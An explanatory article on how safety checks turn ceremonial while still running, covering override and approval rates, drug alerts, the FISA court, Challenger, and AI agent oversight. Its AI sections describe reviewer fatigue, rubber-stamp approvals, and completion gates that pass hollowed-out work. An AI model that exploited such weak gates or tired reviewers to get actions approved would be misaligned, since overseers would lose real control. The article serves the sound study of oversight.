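# How to detect that a safety check has become ceremonial while still running

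## What a safety check does and how it can stop doing it

A safety check is any step meant to find and stop an unsafe action before it happens. A person, a committee or a piece of software can carry it out. Pharmacists check prescriptions, ethics boards check research plans, airlines check aircraft before departure, and AI developers check a new model before they release it. Most checks leave a record, such as a signature, a ticked form or a line in a log. Managers, inspectors and courts mostly see these records, which can keep accumulating long after the check has stopped preventing unsafe actions.

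Before each shift in a warehouse, a forklift driver walks round the truck, tries the brakes, horn and lifting chains, and fills in a sheet. If the driver marks a fault, the truck stays parked until a supervisor decides what to do. If the warehouse gets busier, one driver might fill in the whole week's sheets on Monday. Another might walk round the truck while thinking about her first delivery. A third might mark the same soft brakes every morning, and the supervisor might write "OK to use" each time because there is no spare truck. The sheet might also date from an older model and have no line for the battery connector, the part that catches fire on the new trucks. An auditor who counts signatures would still find all of them, but the inspection would no longer keep unsafe trucks off the floor.

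An inspection in that condition is a ceremonial check, meaning that it still runs and leaves records, but removing it would change almost no outcome. Removing a load-bearing check would let more unsafe cases go ahead. The test is whether more unsafe trucks would go out if the warehouse abolished the inspection tomorrow. A check can be ceremonial even when the people running it work hard, are sincere and follow procedure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI, sets a similar standard, under which effective oversight "reduces occurrence and severity of harms".

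The removal test needs some care. Mechanics who know an inspection is coming may fix the brakes the evening before, so the inspection finds nothing even though it prompted the repair. When two effective checks run in sequence, removing either one changes little but removing both changes a great deal, so it makes sense to test them as a pair. A check can also be worse than none if people trust it and take less care themselves. Hardly anyone can run the test, because removing a check could get people hurt. Since the evidence is nearly always indirect, it helps to define exactly what one would like to measure.

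### Counting what a check catches

A flag is a warning, failed item or refusal that the check produces. Each case is either safe or unsafe, and the check either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. The numbers below are for an invented warehouse with 1,000 truck inspections, 20 of which involve an unsafe truck.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe truck (20) | 16 correct flags | 4 misses |
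| Safe truck (980) | 49 false alarms | 931 correct passes |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe cases that the check flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5 percent. If p stands for the share of unsafe cases among all cases, then

share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

which for the warehouse is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065, or 65 flags in 1,000 inspections. Three quarters of those flags are false alarms. That is ordinary when unsafe cases are rare, and it does not make the inspection a bad one.

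The formula also shows how little a manager can learn from the number of flags. Drivers who marked faults at random on 6.5 percent of the sheets would produce the same 65 flags and catch, on average, 1.3 of the 20 unsafe trucks. Because the formula multiplies sensitivity by p, losing all sensitivity can lower the share flagged by at most p. If the drivers caught no real faults but kept raising their usual false alarms, the share flagged would fall from 6.5 to 4.9 percent, and a manager might well take that for an improvement in the trucks.

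Flags protect nobody unless someone acts on them. An override is a decision to go ahead despite a flag, and the override rate is the share of flags that end that way. What finally matters is the protection rate, the share of unsafe cases that end up stopped or changed:

protection rate = sensitivity × (1 − override rate on correct flags)

Suppose the supervisor overrides the flags on 52 of the 65 flagged trucks, an override rate of 80 percent, and that 12 of those 52 are among the 16 correct flags. The override rate on correct flags is then 75 percent. Since the drivers caught 16 of the 20 unsafe trucks, the protection rate is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, meaning four unsafe trucks stay parked and 16 go to work. The overall override rate does not determine the protection rate. Had the supervisor overridden all 49 false alarms and only three correct flags, the overall override rate would still be 80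 percent, but the protection rate would be 65 percent.

The approval rate is easy to obtain. It is the share of all submitted cases that the check lets through, either without a flag or after an override. In the warehouse, it is 987 of 1,000.

Nobody in a real warehouse has the table. When a driver misses bad brakes, the truck's sheet looks the same as it would if the brakes were good, so nobody can tell misses from correct passes in the records or compute sensitivity from them. One way around this is a planted error, a known fault that someone puts in front of a check to see whether the check catches it.

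### Four ways a check fails

The warehouse contained four distinct failures, and each acts on a different part of the arithmetic.

The most obvious way a safety check stops working is that people skip it, which makes its sensitivity zero for the skipped cases. Recorded compliance is how often the paperwork shows the check as done, while observed compliance is how often an independent observer or instrument finds that it was done. The two can differ widely, as researchers have found with surgical checklists.

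A safety check can stop working without anyone being dishonest. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic gate that was supposed to block a software release if any test failed. The software looked for specified conditions in stored sensor readings. One of the databases in the test environment had never started properly, so every test that needed it ended in an error and was recorded as "unavailable". The two tests of whether the software stayed silent when it should did not run, and only six of the eight consistency tests did. The gate counted failures only among the tests that had produced a result, found none and passed the release. It would have done the same if no test had produced a result. This went on for about two weeks, and the only outward sign was that the gate finished in 48 seconds, which looked like good performance.

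Jeon repaired the gate by making it compare the number of tests run with the number expected, and by adding a verdict of "unable to determine" that blocks the release. The next run failed on the same six-of-eight result that the gate had been passing for two weeks. The case comes from a single private system, and Jeon, who collected eight more errors of the same form, says the collection cannot show whether such errors are common. The case does show that a gate can record a pass without doing its check, even when every component behaves as its programmer intended.

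Inattention is harder to see, because an observer would still find the reviewer at the desk and the form in use. Sensitivity falls, usually together with the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who isn't reading doesn't object to anything. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests for approval accumulate. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for AI language models, reports repeated warnings in that literature that review turns into sign-off when reviewers have too much to do. Fluent material, which is most of what language models produce, has the same effect.

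In other cases the check detects the problem and people go ahead anyway. Overrides can drive the protection rate toward zero even when sensitivity is excellent. Some overrides are waivers, which give formal permission to go ahead with a case that does not meet a stated requirement. NASA granted such permission for the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets before the Challenger accident of 1986. People's objections can also be overridden. The dissent-bypass rate is the share of recorded objections after which the decision went ahead with neither a change nor a reasoned written answer.

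A flag can also fail to stop an action because nothing connects the two. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on AI systems that write and run software, uses the term "compliance theater" for a control that matches the written policy in form but does nothing about the risk the policy names. In one such arrangement, the reviewer's click "records assent but does not control execution". The paper recommends tracing a proposed action from the approval step to the actual change in the system, to see whether a rejection, an edit or a timeout alters what happens next. Similarly, Chaturvedi and colleagues note that a governance committee may exist and meet without any recorded instance of it changing a decision.

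The last failure is a check that people perform, attend to and obey, but that is highly sensitive to something other than the danger. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of the gates that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task, lists seven ways in which a gate passes work it should refuse. In one of these, called hollowing, a document keeps its structure but loses its content, and the gate passes it because it examines only structure. The study found 14 instances, and states that its rates apply only to its own catalogue. Jeon reports a clearer case from his own work. While removing identifying details from the files for his paper, he relied on a check he had built for that purpose. It was designed to inspect only what he was about to save, so it could not detect the details, which were in what he had already saved.

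A check can have several of these failures at once, so that fixing one leaves another in place. After Jeon's repair, all the tests ran, but the gate still didn't check whether each test could detect what it was supposed to. Later work on the same system found that one detector, which the gate had shown as healthy throughout, was firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points because of a rounding quirk in unrelated data.

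*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes from earlier work four conditions that a human overseer needs to meet: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means that the person can stop or change the action, and without it, flags have no effect. Epistemic access means that the person can get the evidence in time, and without it, even a careful reviewer is inspecting the wrong thing. A lack of self-control would show up as inattention. A lack of fitting intentions can lead to more than one of the four failures, since a reviewer who does not want to find problems can skip the check, skim it or override it.

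### Why organizations keep checks that stop nothing

In the three best-known accounts of how a safety check becomes ceremonial, the cause is not laziness or bad faith. A visitor to the organization would expect to find rather different things depending on the account.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt many of their formal structures (departments, positions, programs and rules) because the surrounding society regards them as proper. Having these structures brings legitimacy, and with it money, staff and protection from blame, whether or not they improve the work. This would explain why researchers kept finding that rules were often broken and decisions often never carried out, which was puzzling under the standard theory that formal structures exist because they coordinate work. One of their examples is No Smoking signs, which are necessary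 "regardless of their enforcement" because a building without them invites a charge of negligence.

Structures that an organization adopts on these grounds often fit its work badly, and close inspection would make the misfit public. So the organization loosens the connection between its formal structure and its daily work, which the sociologists Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Staff work informally, the structure stays intact, and everyone assumes that other people are doing their jobs properly, an assumption they call the logic of confidence. Data on results tend to disappear. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals try to ignore cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement. Inspection continues as a ceremony, and outside bodies such as accrediting agencies go along with it because accepting credentials at face value is more stable than investigating them.

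Meyer and Rowan proposed that such an organization would keep many records of activity but few of results. Organizations in the same industry would have nearly identical checks on paper but differ in practice. Both managers and regulators would resist requests to evaluate a check. These problems would be worst where results are hard to judge, as in schools or research units, and mildest where a customer can inspect the product. Meyer and Rowan offered these ideas as propositions to test, and supported them with illustrations rather than systematic data. They did not regard decoupling as simple fraud. They thought the confidence it sustains may lead people to make things work behind the scenes, so the work can be safe even when the check is ceremonial.

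Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, apply this line of thought to safety departments. They distinguish "safety work", activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. Because preventing injury is so hard to measure, they argue, evidence that people did the safety work takes its place. They add that an organization that gave up such work could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and so could not keep operating. If they are right, failing the removal test will seldom get a check abolished, and old organizations should accumulate ceremonial checks.

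The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA, where people cared a great deal about the results. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she examines why the agency launched the shuttle despite known trouble with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. She attributes the decision to the normalization of deviance, a drift in which people slowly reclassify as acceptable what they once classified as unacceptable. Engineers found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. Each time, according to an excerpt published by the University of Chicago Press, the people responsible redefined the departure from predicted performance as an acceptable risk, and with repetition the sequence became routine. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the drift continued because the engineers applied fixes and the shuttle kept coming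 back, so the fixes seemed to work.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. An action with a 1-in-50 chance of disaster will go well 20 times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that engineers and managers together came to a view of the situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong" while contrary evidence kept arriving. She did not think rule-breaking by managers was the explanation. In *four questions for diane vaughan*, a 2018 interview for the American Sociological Association's Culture Section, she describes a belief in acceptable risk that formed in the working group, under pressure from a wider culture of production and with support from the engineers' professional training.

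In this case, an observer should see almost the reverse of decoupling. Flags are plentiful and correct, capable people discuss them at length, and they give reasons for every decision to proceed. Any one decision could easily look sound by itself, so the problem shows only over time. The limit of what is acceptable moves, nearly always in the permissive direction, and people cite past survival more and more often as a reason to proceed.

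In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use "probative blindness" to describe safety activity that provides assurance even when the evidence doesn't warrant it. "Probative" means tending to prove something. They find the problem with hindsight in past accidents, and also in everyday safety work where no accident has happened. In terms of the two-by-two table, a pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that safe cases pass more often than unsafe ones. In the invented warehouse, 95 percent of safe trucks and 20 percent of unsafe ones pass, so a clean sheet lowers the chance that a truck is unsafe from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent (4 in 935). When the driver marks sheets at random, the chance after a clean sheet is still 2 percent, though everyone who reads the sheet may feel just as reassured.

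On this account, an observer would expect to find sincere people doing thorough work. The check would look ceremonial if no one could describe a finding that would have changed the verdict, or if a planted error left the verdict unchanged. Jeon drew a similar rule from his broken gate, that whoever builds a gate should test it on an input where every case fails, because an input where every case succeeds will never expose the fault.

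The accounts are compatible, and a single check may fit all of them at different times, but they call for different remedies. More inspection is a doubtful remedy for decoupling, since the organization can make the new inspection ceremonial too. A limit that people fix in advance and cannot renegotiate might help against the drift that Vaughan described, because it leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants to go ahead. Before the last Challenger flight, the burden fell instead on the engineers who warned of the low temperatures. Columbia Magazine reports that they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that the launch was unsafe. The obvious step for probative blindness is to try the check on cases whose answer is already known.

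### Ceremonial and substantive review of AI

Recent work on AI oversight makes the same distinction, often in the same words. Chaturvedi and colleagues contrast ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, with substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and the reasoning. They call this the central distinction in their material on oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently because they lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive.

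A common safeguard is to place a human "in the loop", so that the system can produce no output without that person's approval. In their taxonomy *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum and Laux contrast this with a human "on the loop", who stands outside the normal process and can step in. They argue that requiring a person's approval does not make that person an overseer. Someone who does little more than stamp automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight, and a supervisor who monitors the system and can interrupt it may protect people better. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the distinction and concludes that approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight. That is too strong as a general rule, because a routine approval step can still catch the occasional gross error that would get through if the step were removed.

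The distinction is much better developed than the evidence about which side of it any given system falls on. Kasneci and Kasneci's paper is a perspective and doesn't estimate how common fictional oversight is. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that most evaluations of oversight used simulated conditions, that researchers had rarely measured override rates in real use, and that few studies tested whether oversight intercepts harmful outputs. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that organizations track how long reviewers spend on each case, what share of planted errors they detect, and how often they override or escalate the system's recommendations.

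They also warn that a high approval rate may reflect either a good model or a ceremonial review. The warehouse figures show why. The inspection that approved 16 of 20 unsafe trucks had an overall approval rate of 98.7 percent. A perfect inspection would have stopped only those 20 trucks and approved 98.0 percent.

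## What override and approval rates show

People who suspect that a check has become ceremonial usually look first at its override rate, because it is easy to compute. Hospital prescribing software logs every warning it displays and whether the doctor then changed the order or went ahead, so an analyst can calculate the share of warnings overridden across millions of orders without opening a patient's chart. The main weakness of the measure is that the log doesn't show whether a warning was right. The log also leaves out exceptions granted elsewhere, such as waivers.

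### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a drug database, and displays an alert if it finds a problem such as a dangerous interaction between two drugs. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of 34 studies of interaction alerts by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, found override rates from 55 to 98 percent. The largest study covered about 3.1 million alerts at ten US sites and found a rate of 91 percent. The newest pooled estimate is 79.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7), from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a review of 44 studies by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025). For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, Bell, Garfield and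 colleagues (2018) watched prescribers at work on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and saw them override 69 percent of 199 alerts.

Some of the variation in override rates between studies comes from how the rates are measured. Two of the studies that Villa Zapata and colleagues list cover exactly 24,849 alerts, each at two outpatient sites in Massachusetts over 36 months. One counts 14,966 overrides (60 percent) and the other 13,766 (55 percent). If these are the same alerts, as seems likely, different counting methods changed the rate by five points. Villa Zapata and colleagues add that hospitals differ in which interactions they consider worth an alert, and that drug databases differ in which interactions they classify as major. Two hospitals' override rates may therefore differ because they use different databases.

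Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues studied whether doctors were wrong to override alerts. Doctors had overridden 82,889 (52.6 percent) of the 157,483 alerts on about two million outpatient orders, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports that the researchers reviewed a subset of these overrides and judged an average of 53 percent appropriate, which means that doctors in those cases had reasonably ignored a poor warning.

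The average hides large differences between kinds of alert. The first two columns of figures below are Nanji's results, as tabulated in Poly, Islam and colleagues' 2020 review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate.

| Subject of the alert | Override rate | Appropriate share of overrides | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
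|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at nearly the same rate, but most of the allergy overrides were justified and most of the kidney overrides were not. Judged by the override log alone, the two alerts would have looked equally useless.

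A higher override rate can even accompany better judgment. In another study, of inpatients at a 793-bed hospital, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 73.3 percent of alerts and that about 60 percent of those overrides were appropriate (*73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*, Becker's Hospital Review). The override rate was 20 points higher than in the outpatient study, but inappropriate overrides made up only slightly more of the alerts, about 29 percent compared with about 25 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different mixes of alerts.

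### The same override rate with opposite results

Suppose doctors at a hospital write 10,000 orders, 100 of them unsafe. A safety check flags 90 of the unsafe orders and 990 of the safe ones, for a total of 1,080 flags. Its sensitivity is 90 percent and its false-alarm rate is 10 percent, but only one flag in twelve is correct.

Careful reviewers override 980 of the false flags and, by mistake, nine of the correct ones, for a total of 989 overrides and a rate of 92 percent. They act on the other 91 flags and stop 81 unsafe orders. If the reviewers stopped reading and overrode the same number of flags at random, they would still act on 91 flags, but only about eight of those would concern an unsafe order.

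| Reviewers | Override rate | Unsafe orders stopped | Appropriate share of overrides | Override rate on correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every flag | 92% | 81 | 99% | 10% |
| Override at random | 92% | about 8 | 92% | 92% |
| Override everything | 100% | 0 | 92% | 100% |

With 91 flags heeded, the check could have stopped anywhere from none to all 90 unsafe orders, and the log would look the same.

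These proportions are plausible. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers read the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged only 28 of them, or 7.3 percent, clinically relevant. They had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts at that hospital was probably higher. Doctors had not overridden 182 of the 382 alerts. Even if all 28 relevant alerts were among those 182, doctors had gone along with 154 irrelevant ones. A low override rate can therefore mean that doctors are changing good prescriptions in response to irrelevant alerts.

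### Judging the overrides

The most direct improvement is to read a sample of the overrides and decide which were justified. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, a group of doctors, pharmacists and nurses typically wrote criteria for each type of alert from guidelines and earlier research. Reviewers then checked each override and the doctor's entered reason against the patient's chart. For example, "Will monitor" could justify overriding a dose alert if monitoring was an accepted way to manage the risk.

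Reviewers who used the same criteria agreed well. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. This shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria are right. Across the 23 studies, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent, and for interaction alerts alone from 0 to 95 percent. The zero seems to rest on a study in which Villa Zapata and colleagues count only 15 overridden interaction alerts, but the range would still be wide without it. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similarly wide range, with inappropriate overrides making up anywhere from 3.2 percent to more than 90 percent of the total.

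There is some evidence that judgments of whether an override was appropriate correspond to real risk to patients. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which adverse drug events followed 9.4 percent of overrides judged inappropriate and 4.3 percent of those judged appropriate.

In the invented hospital, reviewers who overrode every flag would still have 92 percent of their overrides classified as appropriate, because 92 percent of the flags were false. A hospital with a check that raises mostly false flags can therefore report an excellent appropriateness score even if its reviewers stop nothing. The override rate on correct flags is a better measure. It is 10 percent for the careful reviewers and 100 percent for those who override everything. To calculate it, someone has to examine the flags that reviewers heeded as well as those they overrode. If that is too much work, the number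 of inappropriate overrides per 10,000 orders is a fair substitute. It is nine for the careful reviewers and 82 for those who decide at random.

Splitting the override rate by severity requires no chart review. Doctors who read their alerts should be readier to dismiss a warning about a rash than one about a fatal reaction. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of the alerts overall, including 98.5 percent of those for potentially life-threatening reactions, such as anaphylaxis, and 98.9 percent of those for other reactions.

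Such a flat rate looks like inattention, but false alarms could also explain it. In only 9.7 percent of the alerts, the ordered drug was the one listed as an allergen in the patient's record. The others concerned a related drug. In 70 percent of the alerts, the patient had already received the ordered drug, often after the allergy was recorded, which suggests that many of these patients could tolerate it. But if past tolerance were the reason for the overrides, prescribers should have overridden fewer alerts for the other patients. They overrode 98.9 percent of alerts for patients who had received the drug before and 98.8 percent for those with no such record. Masud and colleagues consider both false alarms and automatic clicking, and their data cannot separate the two. Both could easily be true, since people can learn to click without reading after years of false alarms.

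Override rates can also vary with the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients who are genetically slow to clear certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37 percent of the alerts, including 30 percent for patients with the poorest clearance and 39 percent for those with intermediate clearance. They overrode 60 percent for patients who had used such painkillers before, and the study's counts imply a rate of only about 4 percent for patients who had not. These clinicians were responding to something about the case, but the rates don't show whether they responded correctly. Rates also ranged from 4 percent in emergency medicine to 57 percent in rheumatology, which could reflect different patients or different habits.

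Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, use the same reasoning to separate fatigue from bad judgment. If people are tired of alerts in general, they should override all types at similarly high rates. In Nanji's outpatient study, the rates varied considerably by alert type, and doctors were especially likely to override interaction alerts wrongly. Ray and colleagues suspect that the doctors underestimated the danger of interactions, perhaps because the alerts conveyed it badly. If so, clearer wording might help, whereas cutting the number of alerts could remove some that patients need.

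Few researchers measure alert fatigue directly. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined it in measurable terms, by counting alerts. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. They propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained, statistically significant fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a busy season. An appropriate response is acting on a warning that warrants action or overriding one that doesn't. Ray and colleagues call this definition hypothetical and recommend testing it.

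The proposed measure improves on the raw override rate because it tracks change over time and accounts for the quality of each decision. But it needs a baseline from a period when the check worked, so a check that was ceremonial from its first day would show no fall. False flags can also dominate this measure. In the invented hospital, the careful reviewers respond appropriately to 98 percent of flags and the random ones to about 85 percent, which is a modest drop for a check that has lost nine tenths of its value. If the random reviewers then began overriding every flag, their score would rise to 92 percent. Tracking correct flags and false flags separately would avoid this problem.

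### When a check approves nearly everything

Other checks are suspect because they almost never object. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) recommends comparing a reviewer's override rate with the measured error rate of the machine under review. In this literature, "override" means rejecting or changing what a machine proposes, so it corresponds to a flag in the drug-alert studies, not to a decision to ignore one. Ghanem writes that a reviewer who never rejects anything from a fallible machine "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

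The comparison gives a firm upper limit:

sensitivity ≤ share of cases rejected ÷ share of cases that are wrong

If a machine is wrong in 5 percent of cases and the reviewer rejects 1 percent, the reviewer catches at most a fifth of the errors, even if every rejection is correct. A reviewer who rejects 5 percent may still catch none of them, because the rejected cases may all be ones the machine got right. A low rejection rate can therefore show that a check is failing, but a high one can't show that it works. The calculation also requires an independently measured error rate for the same kind of case.

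The same calculation applies to ignored alerts. Prescribers at the Alabama hospital acted on 1.1 percent of their allergy alerts. If just 5 percent of the alerts deserved action, prescribers acted on at most about a fifth of those.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a useful test case because its judges have used figures to respond to accusations of rubber-stamping. The court decides whether the government may wiretap or search people it suspects of acting for foreign powers. It works in secret and normally hears only the government's side. Official statistics showed that it approved more than 99 percent of applications. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee explaining why he thought that number was misleading.

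Walton (2013) wrote that the official statistics counted only final applications. The government normally has to submit a proposed version at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A staff lawyer at the court reads the proposal, questions the government by telephone and writes an analysis for the judge, who may ask for more facts or signal that part of the request will be denied. The government can then amend the application or drop it, so most objections have already led to changes or withdrawals by the time a final version arrives.

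Walton then reported that from July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters, either to the information the government provided or to the powers it received. The court released the figure to rebut the charge that it was a rubber stamp, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. spy court lists changes it forces in surveillance requests* (2013). Walton conceded that deciding what counts as a substantial change, and whether the court alone caused it, "can be a judgment call".

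He also pointed out that ordinary courts approve an even larger share of wiretaps in criminal cases. From 2008 to 2012, they declined to authorize five of 13,593. That comparison is reassuring only if you already believe that ordinary courts review wiretaps carefully, which their approval rate cannot establish.

The approval rate depends on whether one counts final or proposed applications, and both counts are now public. For 2025, the Department of Justice (2026) reported that the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and modified eight of them. The courts' administrators counted 257 proposed applications, including those for physical searches alone. The judges granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. They therefore changed or refused 39 percent of the proposed applications, compared with 3 percent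 of the final ones.

So Walton was right that little can be concluded from the 99 percent figure. The removal test also supports him, because nobody would have made those particular changes without the court. It is harder to tell how much the changes mattered, and the count of modified orders can overstate or understate the court's influence. In its report for 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an order as modified if the judge changed the description of a target, shortened the surveillance, or merely added a reporting requirement. It leaves out cases in which the government satisfied the court by supplying more facts without altering the proposed order, although the court's questioning may have mattered most in those cases.

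Trends are no easier to interpret. For the same types of application, the judges changed or refused 26 percent in 2024 and 39 percent in 2025. Either stricter judges or sloppier applications could explain the rise. A government that expected the judges to trim its requests could also ask for more than it needed, which would increase the number of modifications without protecting anyone.

The most serious objection to Walton's reply is that the judges rely on the government's statement that its facts are correct, with no opposing lawyer to dispute them. The FBI is supposed to guarantee those facts through its Woods Procedures, under which an agent compiles a file with a document supporting every factual claim in an application, and a supervisor certifies having reviewed it. The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures*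 (2021) examined a sample of 29 applications that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, and found that all 29 broke the procedures. The department then notified the court of 209 errors in them, four of which it considered material. The files generally held no evidence of how thorough the supervisors' reviews had been.

The department described the other errors as minor, such as misspelled words and slightly wrong dates. According to a passage of the audit quoted in emptywheel's *The Two New Material Errors Are the News from the IG Report* (2021), 124 of 201 were more serious, including unsupported facts and misidentified sources.

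The court had already approved all the applications that contained these errors. The inspector general didn't judge which errors were material, so the audit doesn't show how many of the 29 applications the court should have refused. It also doesn't show the errors that judges caught, because the sample included only approved applications. But it does show that a court can regularly change the scope and terms of what it approves while false statements go through. Walton's 24.4 percent measures how the judges respond to the contents of an application. The accuracy of those contents depends on the FBI's own check, which had serious gaps.

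### How workload drives overrides

A reviewer's attention depends partly on workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this for AI agents that run commands and edit files. Software called the guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead automatically, and a person reviews the rest. The model is a simulation, and no human reviewers took part.

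Turan assumes that the reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity C, and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at review number n is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. The chance of catching one falls to 60 percent by the 45th review and stays at 20 percent from the 65th onward. A dangerous action can get through if the guard fails to send it for review or if a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold makes the guard miss fewer dangerous actions but makes the reviewer miss more.

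Turan ran the model on 125 actions, chosen to be difficult, of which 83 needed a person's approval or should never have run.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for review at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

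For every capacity, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two thirds to three quarters. When Turan evaluated the guard without a tiring reviewer, and counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to send almost everything for review. A designer who treats human attention as unlimited would therefore choose a setting that performs worse once the model includes reviewer fatigue.

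Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If real reviewers tire more slowly, or recover after a break, the best setting changes. Ray and colleagues note that earlier hospital studies found inconsistent and nonlinear links between the number of alerts and how often doctors accept them, which suggests that the real relationship is less regular. The percentages also depend on one author's opinion of which actions were dangerous. When three AI personas with different attitudes to risk labelled the same actions, their kappa was only 0.52, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Without agreed criteria like those in the hospital studies, even the count of correct flags is open to dispute.

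The model does show that adding flags to a check can reduce the protection it gives, provided that people pay less attention as flags increase. Suppose a committee at the invented hospital removes half of the alerts, including ten of the 90 correct ones, so that sensitivity drops from 90 to 80 percent. If the random clickers start reading again and heed half of the correct flags that remain, they stop 40 unsafe orders instead of eight. The gain depends entirely on whether they start reading again. Villa Zapata and colleagues describe a hospital project that cut the number of interaction alerts by removing unimportant ones, but the researchers didn't fully assess the effect on overrides or patients.

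### What happens when the rate becomes a target

Careful and careless reviewers can both meet a limit on the override rate. Suppose a manager at the invented hospital finds the 92 percent rate embarrassing and caps it at 80 percent. Doctors must now act on at least 216 of the 1,080 flags. Careful reviewers already act on 91, including 81 of the 90 correct ones, so at least 116 of the 125 additional orders they change or cancel will be safe. Careless reviewers can reach the same 80 percent by cancelling 216 safe orders and no unsafe ones.

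The people who maintain the software can also lower the override rate by deleting the alerts that doctors override most. This is sometimes right. Poly and colleagues recommend revising allergy and duplicate-drug alerts because doctors usually have good reason to override them. But in Nanji's outpatient data, doctors overrode 78 percent of kidney alerts and only 29 percent of duplicate-drug alerts. A team that looked only at these rates would delete the kidney alerts, which doctors were wrong to ignore, and keep the duplicate-drug alerts, which they were right to ignore.

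Requiring a reason for each override can create a record of considered decisions that nobody made. At the Alabama hospital, prescribers selected "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 42.8 percent of overrides, more than any other reason. Physicians there informally told Masud and colleagues that they see so many false alarms that they anticipate the alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

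A quota for objections would create the same problem in checks that approve nearly everything. If an organization expects reviewers to reject or amend a tenth of the documents they see, they can comply most easily by making a trivial change, such as correcting a comma, to every tenth one. The surveillance court tries to guard against this by excluding typographical corrections from its figures, but a judge adding a reporting requirement still counts the same as a judge removing a target.

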